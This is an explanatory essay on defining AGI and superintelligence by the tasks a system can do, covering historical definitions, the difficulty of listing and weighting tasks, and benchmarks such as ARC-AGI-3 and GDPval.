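# Defining AGI and superintelligence by task coverage, and the problem of listing the relevant tasks

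## What does it mean to define AGI or superintelligence by tasks?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly a human's breadth of competence. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means a system that far exceeds humans across nearly all domains. Neither term has an agreed definition. Under many proposed definitions, an AI is generally intelligent if it can do most or all of the tasks that humans can do, and superintelligent if it does them far better. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a group that evaluates AI systems, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed humans "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks".

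A task is a situation together with a rule for scoring what someone does in it. "Translate a contract" becomes a task once somebody specifies the contract, the two languages and the standard for a good translation. Applying a task-based definition requires saying which tasks count, and there is no ready-made list of human abilities. The enumeration problem is the difficulty of drawing up a list of tasks that is both complete and uncontroversial.

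The lack of an agreed definition makes it hard to tell whether AGI already exists. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that four researchers had argued in *Nature* earlier in the year that generally intelligent machines already exist "by reasonable standards". Their conclusion depends on which standards count as reasonable. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, writes that AGI arrived several years ago by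 some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

### How the wording developed

The term first appeared in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud worried that new technologies, including "advanced artificial general intelligence", would make military confrontation unstable. He meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to work with general knowledge and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples included organising a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Such systems did not have to be conscious or have any competence irrelevant to their use. His definition therefore compares machines with humans both by the brain's complexity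 and speed and by the work they can do, while most later authors kept only the comparison of work.

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, independently coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which appeared in 2007 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, explains that the aim was to return to the field's founding ambition of studying intelligence as a whole. The book does not mention humans when it describes AGI systems as able to handle "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and to learn to deal with problems that were unknown to them when they were built. The more familiar version of Legg and Goertzel's definition is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically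 do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who compare nine definitions in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, note that this one leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?"

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had already proposed a test based on paid work, which he called the "employment test". OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", on its page *Our vision for the future of AGI*. That description doesn't mention work or tasks, or set a threshold such as "most".

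Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has also used two wordings. The radio programme Science Friday quotes him as saying that AGI should manage "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In a later interview, summarised in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he said it should have all the cognitive abilities that humans have, and added, "And I mean all." A system with one gap could meet the first standard but not the second. The later wording also refers to abilities instead of tasks, which is a larger change than it looks because one ability may be used in an indefinite number of tasks.

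Definitions of superintelligence are older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that such a machine could design still better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. The inference depends on the word "all" and would not apply to a machine that surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity except machine design.

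The philosopher Nick Bostrom used looser wording. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Wikipedia quotes a later version that says "virtually all domains of interest", and in a piece for the website Edge he wrote of "every significant cognitive domain". "Every" sounds stricter than "virtually all", but "significant" loosens the definition somewhat, since somebody must decide which domains are significant.

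### Six blanks to fill

For all their differences, these definitions are ways of filling in one form. The form has six blanks:

- a task space, meaning all the tasks the definition covers, whether or not anyone has written them down;
- weights, which fix how much each task counts;
- a comparator, meaning the humans who set the standard;
- a pass mark, such as matching the comparator or far surpassing it;
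- the share of tasks the system must pass;
- limits on time, cost and tools.

In symbols, let *w*(*t*) be the weight of task *t*, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let *p*(*t*) be 1 if the system reaches the pass mark on *t* within the limits, and 0 if it does not. The system qualifies when

Σ *w*(*t*) · *p*(*t*) ≥ *θ*

where the sum runs over the whole task space and *θ* is the required share. "Most" puts *θ* just above one half. "All" puts it at 1. "Virtually all" and "pretty much any" put it somewhere below 1, at a figure their users have not given.

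| Definition | Task space | Share | Comparator | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | industrial and military operations that need human intelligence | "essentially any" | a human brain | usable in its place |
| OpenAI, Charter | economically valuable work | "most" | "humans" | outperform |
| Hassabis, in Science Friday | cognitive tasks humans can do | "pretty much any" | "humans" | be able to do |
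| METR, for its own use | non-physical work, including months-long projects | "vast majority" | experts | automate at expert level |
| Good | intellectual activities | "all" | the cleverest human | far surpass |
| Bostrom | fields, including wisdom and social skills | "practically every" | the best human brains | much smarter |

The table has no columns for weights or limits because they would be almost empty. But "most" has no meaning without weights. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and a system might meet the definition by one of these measures and not by another. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of AGI discourse, argues that definitions present AGI as a technical topic while implicitly making value-laden choices. That seems right at least for weights, since no measurement will determine how much comforting a child should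 count relative to filing a tax return.

Limits on tools and time matter as much. Burnell and colleagues propose giving humans and machines the same tasks, instructions and access to tools. They would also record speed, because a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. They concede that when whole systems are tested, the intelligence attributed to a model depends on its harness, the software around it that controls its tools and memory. They liken this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the standard one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If a definition doesn't specify the harness, either score could be used to judge whether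 the model meets it.

### One system, several verdicts

Suppose the task space contains ten equally weighted tasks. A system beats the median adult at nine of them and the best expert at three. Is it an AGI?

| Comparator | "Most" (at least six) | "Virtually all" (say, nine) | "All" (ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | yes | yes | no |
| Best expert | no | no | no |

The system is the same in every cell, so two people who agree on every score can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, without either being wrong about the system. Weighting the tasks can also reverse the verdict. If the one task that the system fails against the median adult carries 60% of the weight, perhaps because people spend most of their working time on it, the nine tasks it passes carry only 40%, and the system no longer meets even the "most" threshold.

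No actual person is the median adult at everything. Most adults would also fail a test that required them to beat the median at every ability, even though the median sounds like a modest standard. If the ten abilities were statistically independent, a randomly chosen adult would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating the median at all ten. About 1% of adults would beat it at nine or more, and about 38% at six or more. Human abilities are correlated to some extent, so the true figures would be higher, but most people would still fall short on at least one ability. Using the best expert as the comparator makes the test harder still, because a different person may be the best at each ability, and the machine would have to beat all ten of them at what they do best.

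*What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the same worry about jobs. If there were a vocational exam for every economically important occupation, probably no single human could pass many of them. The essay calls the standard a bit "unfair" for that reason, but suggests that an AGI with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could teach itself the required skills much faster than a person could.

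Researchers have proposed different groups of people to compare machines with. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues use percentiles of adults who already have the relevant skill, so they would compare a machine's English prose only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The choice matters most when few people have the skill. The median adult cannot perform an appendectomy, so a machine could outperform that adult at surgery with very little ability, but it would need a lot to outperform the median surgeon. For everyday tasks such as following a conversation, the two groups are nearly the same.

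### Doing a task or learning it

This form of definition doesn't specify when the system must be able to do the tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions along two axes. The first is whether the system can do tasks out of the box or can learn to do them. The second is scope, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The scope in OpenAI's Charter is important things humans can do, while Hassabis's "pretty much any cognitive task" refers to anything humans can do. The roboticist Murray Shanahan, whom Morris and colleagues quote, asks for a system that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". His definition also sets the scope by what humans can do, but it requires the ability to learn the tasks rather than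 do them out of the box.

The difference between "can do" and "can learn to do" matters a great deal for people as well as machines. A healthy adult could do few of the world's jobs tomorrow but could learn many of them in a few years. People who call humans "general" usually mean this ability to learn, whereas people who score an AI on a fixed set of exams are usually checking what it can already do.

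Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general in any meaningful sense. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, who plays superbly by human standards but poorly compared with programs that are not especially hard to write. They conclude that people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite time, memory and attention, humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides disagree partly because they assume different limits on the brain, whose scope may well be enormous with unlimited resources but is narrower within one lifetime.

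They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do and can also fill in the gaps where humans are incapable. They require a goal to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they reject the rival definitions for failing at least one of these requirements. On consistency, they argue that a definition tied to human tasks should not use the word "general". This is the weaker objection, since the goal could be renamed "human-range intelligence" with little loss, although they insist that semantics matter when a whole field is choosing what to aim for. Renaming would not answer their objection about assessment, which is that checking whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work would require benchmarking it against "an ever growing set of tasks".

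### A definition and a test

That last complaint confuses the definition of AGI with a test for it, which only supplies evidence that a particular system is AGI. A driving examiner watches a candidate for perhaps forty minutes, on a few roads and in one day's weather. Competence at driving also covers roads the examiner will never see, so being a competent driver is not the same as having passed the test. The test can still be useful, even if it fails some competent drivers and passes some incompetent ones.

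MIRI's essay separates the idea of general intelligence from the tests for it. It describes general intelligence as the capacity for efficient optimisation across domains, then offers four possible tests: fooling half the judges in a half-hour conversation, making coffee in a stranger's house, earning a university degree, and doing economically important jobs. It favours the jobs test but anticipates choosing a new working definition within twenty years. Since the test could be replaced while the idea stayed the same, the essay does not treat the test as the meaning of the term.

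The history of chess shows why this caution is sensible. In 1976 Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring the world "within an ace" of machine ultraintelligence. Machines later surpassed the best human players without acquiring the other intellectual abilities covered by Good's 1965 definition. Chess strength therefore proved a poor sign that ultraintelligence was near, though this gave no reason to abandon the definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, is similarly cautious about its own benchmark. After Astra's result, it noted that reaching the top of the scale is not proof of AGI, because closed and deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world, Live Science reports.

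### The enumeration argument

Given that distinction, we can state the enumeration problem as an argument whose premises readers can accept or reject. We call the finite set of tasks in an actual test a task suite.

1. A task-based definition covers a whole task space: all, most or virtually all tasks of some kind.
2. That space is open-ended. People keep inventing new tasks, and no one can write down the full set.
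3. Every task suite is finite.
4. Success on the suite implies success across the space only given some further link between the two.
5. So a task suite alone cannot be the definition.

Some people who favour task-based definitions support the second premise. Morris and colleagues write that it is "impossible to enumerate the full set of tasks" that a sufficiently general intelligence could achieve, and they want a benchmark that keeps growing. But the argument requires only that the space contain tasks the suite leaves out, which would be true of a very large finite space too.

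The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Two systems could both get perfect scores on a suite of a thousand problems, one by using methods that also work on new problems and the other by using only a stored answer for each of the thousand. Their scores would be the same, though only the first system has any claim to generality. The two would perform differently on tasks outside the suite, but to infer this an evaluator needs more than the scores, such as knowledge of how the systems work or how the tasks were chosen.

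Someone could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first premise and stipulating that AGI just means passing a certain suite of tasks. A contract or a regulation may have good reason to define it that way. But passing the suite would then no longer support the expectations that made AGI worth defining. If researchers had stipulated in 1976 that grandmaster chess was ultraintelligence, a chess program that reached that level would have counted as ultraintelligent even though it could not design a better machine. Adding a task to the suite would also change what "AGI" means, even if the intention was only to check for it more carefully.

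A definition that requires a system to do "most" human tasks is easier for a machine to satisfy than one that requires "all" of them, but a claim that the machine satisfies it is also harder to refute. A single clear failure refutes the claim that a system can do every task humans can do, and the critic needs no list of tasks to show this. To refute the claim that it can do most of them, a critic must show that failures make up at least half of the weighted task space, which requires knowing what tasks the space contains and how they are weighted.

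Task-based definitions can still be meaningful despite the enumeration argument. Physicists assert that all copper conducts electricity after testing very little of it, because they have reasons to think that one piece resembles another. The argument shows only that a definition of AGI needs similar reasons to connect the tested tasks to the rest. An evaluator might shrink the space until a test suite covers it, for example by counting only paid work, or might use a formula to weight every possible environment. An evaluator could also draw the suite at random and use sampling statistics to estimate performance on the whole space. If a few mental abilities underlie all the tasks, measuring those abilities could replace the list. If a system learns new tasks quickly enough, its learning speed might be evidence that it can handle the untested ones. Whether the enumeration argument succeeds depends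 on whether these approaches work.

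## Why can't the relevant tasks simply be listed?

The enumeration argument assumes that the space of human tasks is open-ended, which someone might doubt. A committee could merge government catalogues of occupations and school curricula into one very long list, and length alone would not make this impossible. However, two careful committees would write different lists, and the same AI system could pass on one and fail on the other.

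### Where does one task end?

Suppose a system passes eight of ten equally weighted tasks, and giving tax advice is one of the two it fails. One evaluator finds that task too coarse and replaces it with eleven variants, such as advice to a farmer, a pensioner or a company with foreign branches. The system fails all eleven, so if every entry still has equal weight, its score falls from 80% to 40%. Another evaluator keeps tax advice as one task but splits contract translation, which the system passes, into eleven language pairs. The system passes them all, and its score rises from 80% to 90%.

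| List | Tasks | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Failed task split into 11 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Passed task split into 11 | 20 | 18 | 90% |

At 40% the system cannot do "most" of the tasks, while 90% might count as "virtually all". An evaluator can bring the score back to 80% by having the eleven variants share the weight of the task they replaced. But this is only right if the original ten entries are the proper units, and tax advice could just as well have been one of eleven variants of "give professional advice".

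Even arithmetic has no smallest tasks from which to build a list. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, a paper on measuring humans, animals and machines in the same terms, Hernández-Orallo (2015) splits every sum of the form 0 + *x* off from the task of adding two whole numbers. Those sums are trivial, but the rest are as hard as the original task because they still require the general method. He could equally have separated the sums that require carrying, or made a task of 1 + 5 alone, which people learn by heart. Since there are infinitely many sums, the task can be split indefinitely.

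The wording of an instruction can also turn one task into several. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, describes an AI agent that processes documents from an inbox according to a job manual. The least detailed instruction tells the agent only to do this. A more detailed one warns that rules 7 and 42 may conflict, and the most detailed adds that the agent should sometimes ask for more information and sometimes refer the case to a manager. Given the same documents, a system might succeed with the most detailed instruction and fail with the least detailed. Whether this is one task or three depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Counting Actions* (1980), a philosophy dissertation, similarly concludes that whether a person did one thing or two depends on the circumstances and can't be settled in advance by the concept of an action.

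Even if nobody can fix the units, a formula may keep duplicate tasks from adding weight. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed one called Nash averaging, which treats an evaluation as a game. One player chooses a mixture of AI agents to maximise the score, and the other chooses a mixture of tasks to minimise it. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching, and the second player's mixture supplies the task weights. Copying a task gives that player no new option, so the copies share the original's weight.

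Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published scores for 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. Several machines had seemed better than people. Under the new weights the human tied for first place, which suggested that the collection had contained too many games of the kind machines were good at. The tie shows that a claim of superhuman performance can depend on which games somebody happened to include. It doesn't show what machines can do now, since DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 standard Atari games two years later.

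Nash averaging still cannot produce the list that a definition of AGI needs. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights depend on which agents are in the data and that users lose control over them. In the ten-task example, with only one system in the data, the task-choosing player would put all the weight on the tasks that the system fails. The system would score zero on all three lists, a stable but uninformative result. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that if a method is unaffected by copies, its users cannot give important tasks more weight.

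The method is more useful for protecting rankings from manipulation. On a public leaderboard where anyone may submit prompts, a model's supporters could raise its score by submitting many similar prompts that it handles well. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the game-theoretic approach to such cases by treating the prompts as a third player alongside two competing models. This stops the extra prompts from raising the model's score, but somebody must still decide which prompts belong on the leaderboard.

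### Skills in combination

Most real work uses several skills together, so an agreed list of elementary skills would not be a list of tasks. A list of 1,000 skills gives about 8 trillion combinations of five, even if their order makes no difference. Testing one combination every second would take roughly 260,000 years.

Testing the 1,000 skills separately is a poor substitute for testing the tasks that combine them. A system that succeeds 90% of the time at each of five steps will complete all five only 59% of the time, if its failures are independent. Some of the difficulty also lies in combining the skills, since a scientist who has all of them can still write excellent software for the wrong question. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes science as a composite occupation in which people interleave gathering information, building software and judging under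 uncertainty, whereas most evidence on AI and work concerns more bounded tasks.

Hernández-Orallo's analysis helps explain why joining tasks is hard. Suppose an agent has to find a method for a two-part job by trial and error, and each part has a million candidate methods. If the agent can tell how well each part is going, it can search for the two methods separately and needs at most two million trials. Otherwise, it may have to search through a trillion pairs of methods.

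However, the 8 trillion combinations are a problem only if success at one is weak evidence about the others. There are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, but a person who understands addition doesn't need to be tested on each pair. For most human skills, nobody knows how well success at one task predicts success at others.

### Which tasks are cognitive?

Many definitions shorten the list by restricting it to cognitive tasks. Writing an essay is presumably cognitive and carrying bricks presumably isn't, but a lot of skilled work falls between them. A physiotherapist judges an injured knee partly by how it resists pressure. One could try to isolate the cognitive part by asking how well a physiotherapist would do by telephone, with someone else examining the knee. The physiotherapist could still ask good questions but would lose much of the evidence, because pressing the knee is part of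 judging it.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to separating mind from body in this way. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among the field's fallacies, and cites research suggesting that human thought is closely tied to perception, action and emotion. Her objection gives a reason to doubt that human tasks divide neatly into cognitive and physical ones. It doesn't show that an AGI needs a body, because the claim is about people and a machine might do the same tasks by other means.

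Some social tasks also depend on who performs them. A witness must have been present at the event, and a friend who consoles a widow offers a shared past as well as kind words. An AI might find better words and still not perform the same task, because it lacks that past. Evaluators may reasonably leave such tasks out, but they are then deciding that personal history and standing do not count, which doesn't follow from limiting the list to "cognitive" tasks.

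### Who decides what is important?

No useful list could include every conceivable task. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, points out that an unrestricted class of tasks would contain undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in general, such as determining whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. People would also do badly on an unrestricted list. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes an example from the AI researcher François Chollet about planning a route through a set of cities. If the goal changes from the shortest path to the longest, people do worse than one of the simplest rules, going to the farthest city each time.

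Somebody must therefore restrict the list, and Majumdar argues that a restriction that makes the tasks achievable "carries all the substantive content". Definitions often restrict the list with a word such as "important" or, in one version of Bostrom's, "of interest". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, follows Morris and colleagues in asking for tasks with real-world value, which may be social, economic or artistic. Those standards can conflict, since sitting with a dying stranger has great social value but may earn nothing. *Unsocial Intelligence* accordingly describes AGI as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "brave" do.

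Whoever writes the list thus has some power over the verdict, but it is limited. Suppose a definition requires a system to pass tasks carrying 60% of the weight. A system that passes eight tasks out of ten will qualify under every weighting that gives its two failures a combined weight of no more than 40%. People with very different values might therefore agree that it qualifies. Their disagreement would matter in closer cases, or if one of the failures were the task a critic cared about most. Evaluators could publish the range of weightings under which their verdict holds.

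### What nobody thinks to write down

Unlike the tasks discussed so far, some tasks are hard even to name. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that everyday competence rests on background know-how that nobody could fully put into words. He later illustrated this with programs that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. Such a program might include the facts that customers order, eat and pay, but not whether the waitress walked to the table forwards or backwards, or whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. Hardly anyone would think to put these questions in a test, because everyone who has eaten in a restaurant knows the answers.

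Dreyfus was criticising programmers, who in his day had to write down what a machine should know. Today's language models answer the restaurant questions easily because they learned from enormous amounts of text instead of a programmer's list. But evaluators still have to write lists, and they are likely to leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention.

How easy a task seems to people is also a poor guide to how easy it is for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but much less time to refine abstract reasoning. This pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, suggests that people who write a list from memory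 will include calculus and contract law, which took effort to learn, but leave out tasks they do without thinking, such as picking up a wet glass.

The pattern was still visible in 2024, when the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* reported that most experts thought general-purpose AI could write short computer programs but could not do useful household tasks as a robot. Engineers may close that gap, but evaluators would still overlook the skills they use without effort.

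Other tasks are missing because they do not exist yet, since the economy keeps creating new kinds of work. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, require a general-purpose system to cope with tasks that its designers did not foresee. An evaluator can test the system on a secret task, but once that task is on a published list, the designers of the next system can prepare for it. A model can also prove more capable than expected. According to the 2024 report, users have often found new ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release, for instance by prompting it to think step by step.

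### Could a theory of tasks replace the list?

A theory of tasks would let evaluators describe the task space without listing every task, much as chemists can describe any compound in terms of about a hundred elements without having listed every possible compound. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) call for such a theory in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, so that researchers can compare tasks, break them into parts and build new ones with known properties. Aircraft engineers already do this with flying conditions. They know what a change of wind speed in a simulation means physically, and can choose tests that include both ordinary and extreme conditions.

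Their sketch starts with physical tasks. Each task has variables, rules for how they change, a starting state, and states that the agent should reach or avoid. In their example, a vehicle must reach a target before a deadline without running out of energy. Adding friction, wind or a second dimension produces a new task with an exact relation to the first. They also suggest measuring how easy a task is by the proportion of possible action sequences that complete it, which is the chance that an agent acting at random would succeed. If one sequence in a hundred completes each of two tasks, one in ten thousand completes both in succession.

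So far this approach allows principled comparisons only between very small tasks. Thórisson and colleagues say that mapping every action sequence is not feasible for larger tasks, that even doing the dishes involves many variables, and that no full theory exists. In a master's thesis, Belenchia later outlined a version based on cause and effect. Physical measurements would still not settle which tasks matter, since lifting a piano takes far more energy than signing a peace treaty but is less important.

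Hernández-Orallo measures tasks by computation instead. The difficulty of a task, *ħ*, is the logarithm of the number of computational steps that it takes to find an acceptable method for it. To compare tasks *A* and *B*, he imagines a mixed task in which a coin toss decides, on each trial, which of the two the agent faces. The distance between them is

*d*(*A*, *B*) = 2*ħ*(½*A* ⊕ ½*B*) − *ħ*(*A*) − *ħ*(*B*)

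where ⊕ stands for the mixing. Suppose *A* and *B* each have a difficulty of 20. If one method solves both, the mixed task also has a difficulty of 20, and the distance is 0. If they need unrelated methods and the mixed task has a difficulty of 40, the distance is 40. One task *covers* another if finding a method for both takes no more effort than finding one for the first alone. Addition without any zeros covers the sums that include them, for example.

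This comes closest to a principled way of counting tasks, since an evaluator could keep one task from each group at distance zero and discard the rest. But the difficulty of many tasks would take a great deal of computation to determine, and it depends on how much error the evaluator tolerates. Nobody has even defined an acceptable method for consoling a friend. Coverage also concerns only the best method for a task. Hernández-Orallo warns that other methods for the first task need not work on the second, and a system that passes the first may be using one of those other methods. He allows that the breadth of a task may not be a meaningful notion.

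*Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) takes a more practical approach and compares tasks by measuring how much the programs that solve them differ. This requires tasks that have known programs as solutions. Like any measure of similarity, it also requires a decision about which differences matter. Psychologists face the same decision with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly. Some tests ask people to repeat a string of digits, and others ask them to notice when an item matches one that appeared a few steps earlier. *How to build a cognitive ontology* notes that researchers still debate whether such tests measure exactly the same process.

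### Health, literacy and driving

Nobody has listed everything a healthy body can do or every text a literate person can read, and no test could include them all, just as no driving test could include every situation on the road. Doctors and teachers still have useful tests for health and literacy. Whether a short list of tasks could also work for an AI depends on why these tests work.

A driving test can concentrate on what learners get wrong, such as mirrors and junctions, because the examiner can assume abilities that nearly all adults have. Candidates can tell a child from a lamppost, know that a child may run after a ball that rolls into the road, and understand a police officer's wave. Over the years, accident records show whether the people who pass go on to drive safely. Doctors also rely on people being alike. A few blood measurements are informative because human organs are connected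 in much the same way in every patient.

Aircraft tests work even though aircraft don't resemble humans. Engineers test an aircraft at a limited number of speeds and altitudes, then use physics to infer how it will behave at many others.

Evaluators of AI have less basis for generalizing from the tasks they test. A system might handle every junction in a driving test correctly and still lack an ability so basic that examiners have never checked for it, because every human candidate has had it. There is also no equivalent of aerodynamics that relates success at one intellectual task to success at another. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI greatly improved performance on some tasks within an occupation and worsened it on others, with a boundary between them that was hard to predict. This jagged profile weakens the inference from tested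 tasks to untested ones.

In other respects an AI is easier to test than a person. Evaluators can run identical copies of a model through millions of trials, including simulated emergencies too dangerous for a learner driver, and each copy's results are evidence about the others. They can also keep records of how models perform after release, as the authorities do with drivers, though a new model may behave quite differently from the one before it. Such records build up quickly for a single everyday activity such as driving, but would take much longer to cover nearly everything that humans can do.

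## Can the list be limited to work that people are paid for?

The most popular way to restrict the list of tasks is to include only paid work. Governments already keep catalogues of occupations, and wages can serve as weights, so no committee has to invent them. Even comforting a child has a market price, at least when a nanny does it.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson proposed his employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. His lecture slides list convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer as sample jobs. Most later versions of the idea leave out physical work such as cleaning.

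Nilsson at first required AI programs to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". MIRI's essay *What is AGI?* recounts that he later required only that machines be able to automate those jobs. Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

The change makes the test harder to apply, because employment records can show that machines have replaced workers but not whether they could replace those still employed. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, concludes that economic definitions of AGI cannot be used to decide whether current systems qualify without evidence that machines are substituting for labour. Requiring that evidence seems too strict for a definition of ability, since licensing laws or customers' habits can keep people in jobs that a machine could do.

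The vocational exams that MIRI's essay proposes, one for each job on a canonical list, would test ability directly. Many already exist, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence, but they don't test abilities that every human candidate has. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, makes the same point about tests designed for humans in general. He adds that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did, in which case its score on their exam may be a poor measure of its usefulness.

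A machine can also pass an exam by a method that is no help with any other job. MIRI's essay mentions Google's early driverless cars, which relied on precise, pre-made maps of almost every road. Nilsson hoped for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, but a thousand separate programs, each built for one exam, would also pass a thousand exams. MIRI's essay calls such a collection a "Kludge AI" and says it lacks general intelligence.

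### What the Charter criterion would require

OpenAI's Charter sets the criterion of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Applying it requires a list of work, a weight for each item and a standard of success. The choice of weights can decide whether a system meets the criterion. Suppose an economy consists of 60 care workers, who each work 30 hours a week at $20 an hour, and 40 lawyers, who each work 60 hours a week at $100 an hour. The lawyers make up 40% of the workforce, but they work 57% of the hours and earn 87% of the wages. A system that outperformed every lawyer and no care worker would meet the criterion if work were weighted by hours or wages, but not if it were weighted by headcount.

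Researchers often use O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, as the list of paid tasks. It breaks each occupation into short task statements, such as "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests", and rates how frequent, important and relevant each task is. It also describes occupations by broader skills and work activities.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used O\*NET to build OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable tasks. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector they picked about five occupations, choosing those that pay the most in total wages and consist mostly of digital work. To decide what was digital, they had a language model classify every task in an occupation, then gave each task a score based on its O\*NET ratings:

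score = (frequency/7 + importance/5 + relevance/100) / 3

The divisors are the highest ratings on the three scales. An occupation counted as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total score.

This is a reasonable way to sort occupations but a questionable way to weight work in a definition. A routine task with ratings of 7, 3 and 100 scores 0.87, while a rare emergency with ratings of 1, 5 and 100 scores 0.71. The routine task counts for more, even if the employer keeps a trained person on duty because of the emergency.

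The official catalogue is also incomplete. US wage statistics list 831 occupations, or 761 without leftover categories such as "Surgeons, All Other". Forty-seven of those 761 had no task list, so an evaluator who relied on the catalogue would have nothing to test for those occupations.

### GDPval

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote GDPval's tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a professional, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Other professionals then compared a model's product with the human's without being told which was which, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. On the 220 public tasks, they rated the product of the best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or as good as the human's 47.6% of the time.

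How much work those tasks cover depends on whether you count skills, activities or tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues found that they involve 25 of 35 O\*NET skills (71%) and 26 of 41 work activities (63%), but only 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks (14%). Total wages helped determine which occupations were included, but they don't affect the headline score, because each occupation contributes five public tasks whatever its share of the economy.

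By February 2026 the best score had risen to 74%, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison published by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro achieved that score, with 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting scored 71%, including 21% ties. The Charter uses the word "outperform", so ties presumably shouldn't count, and without them GPT-5.2 scores about 50%, which is the threshold for "most".

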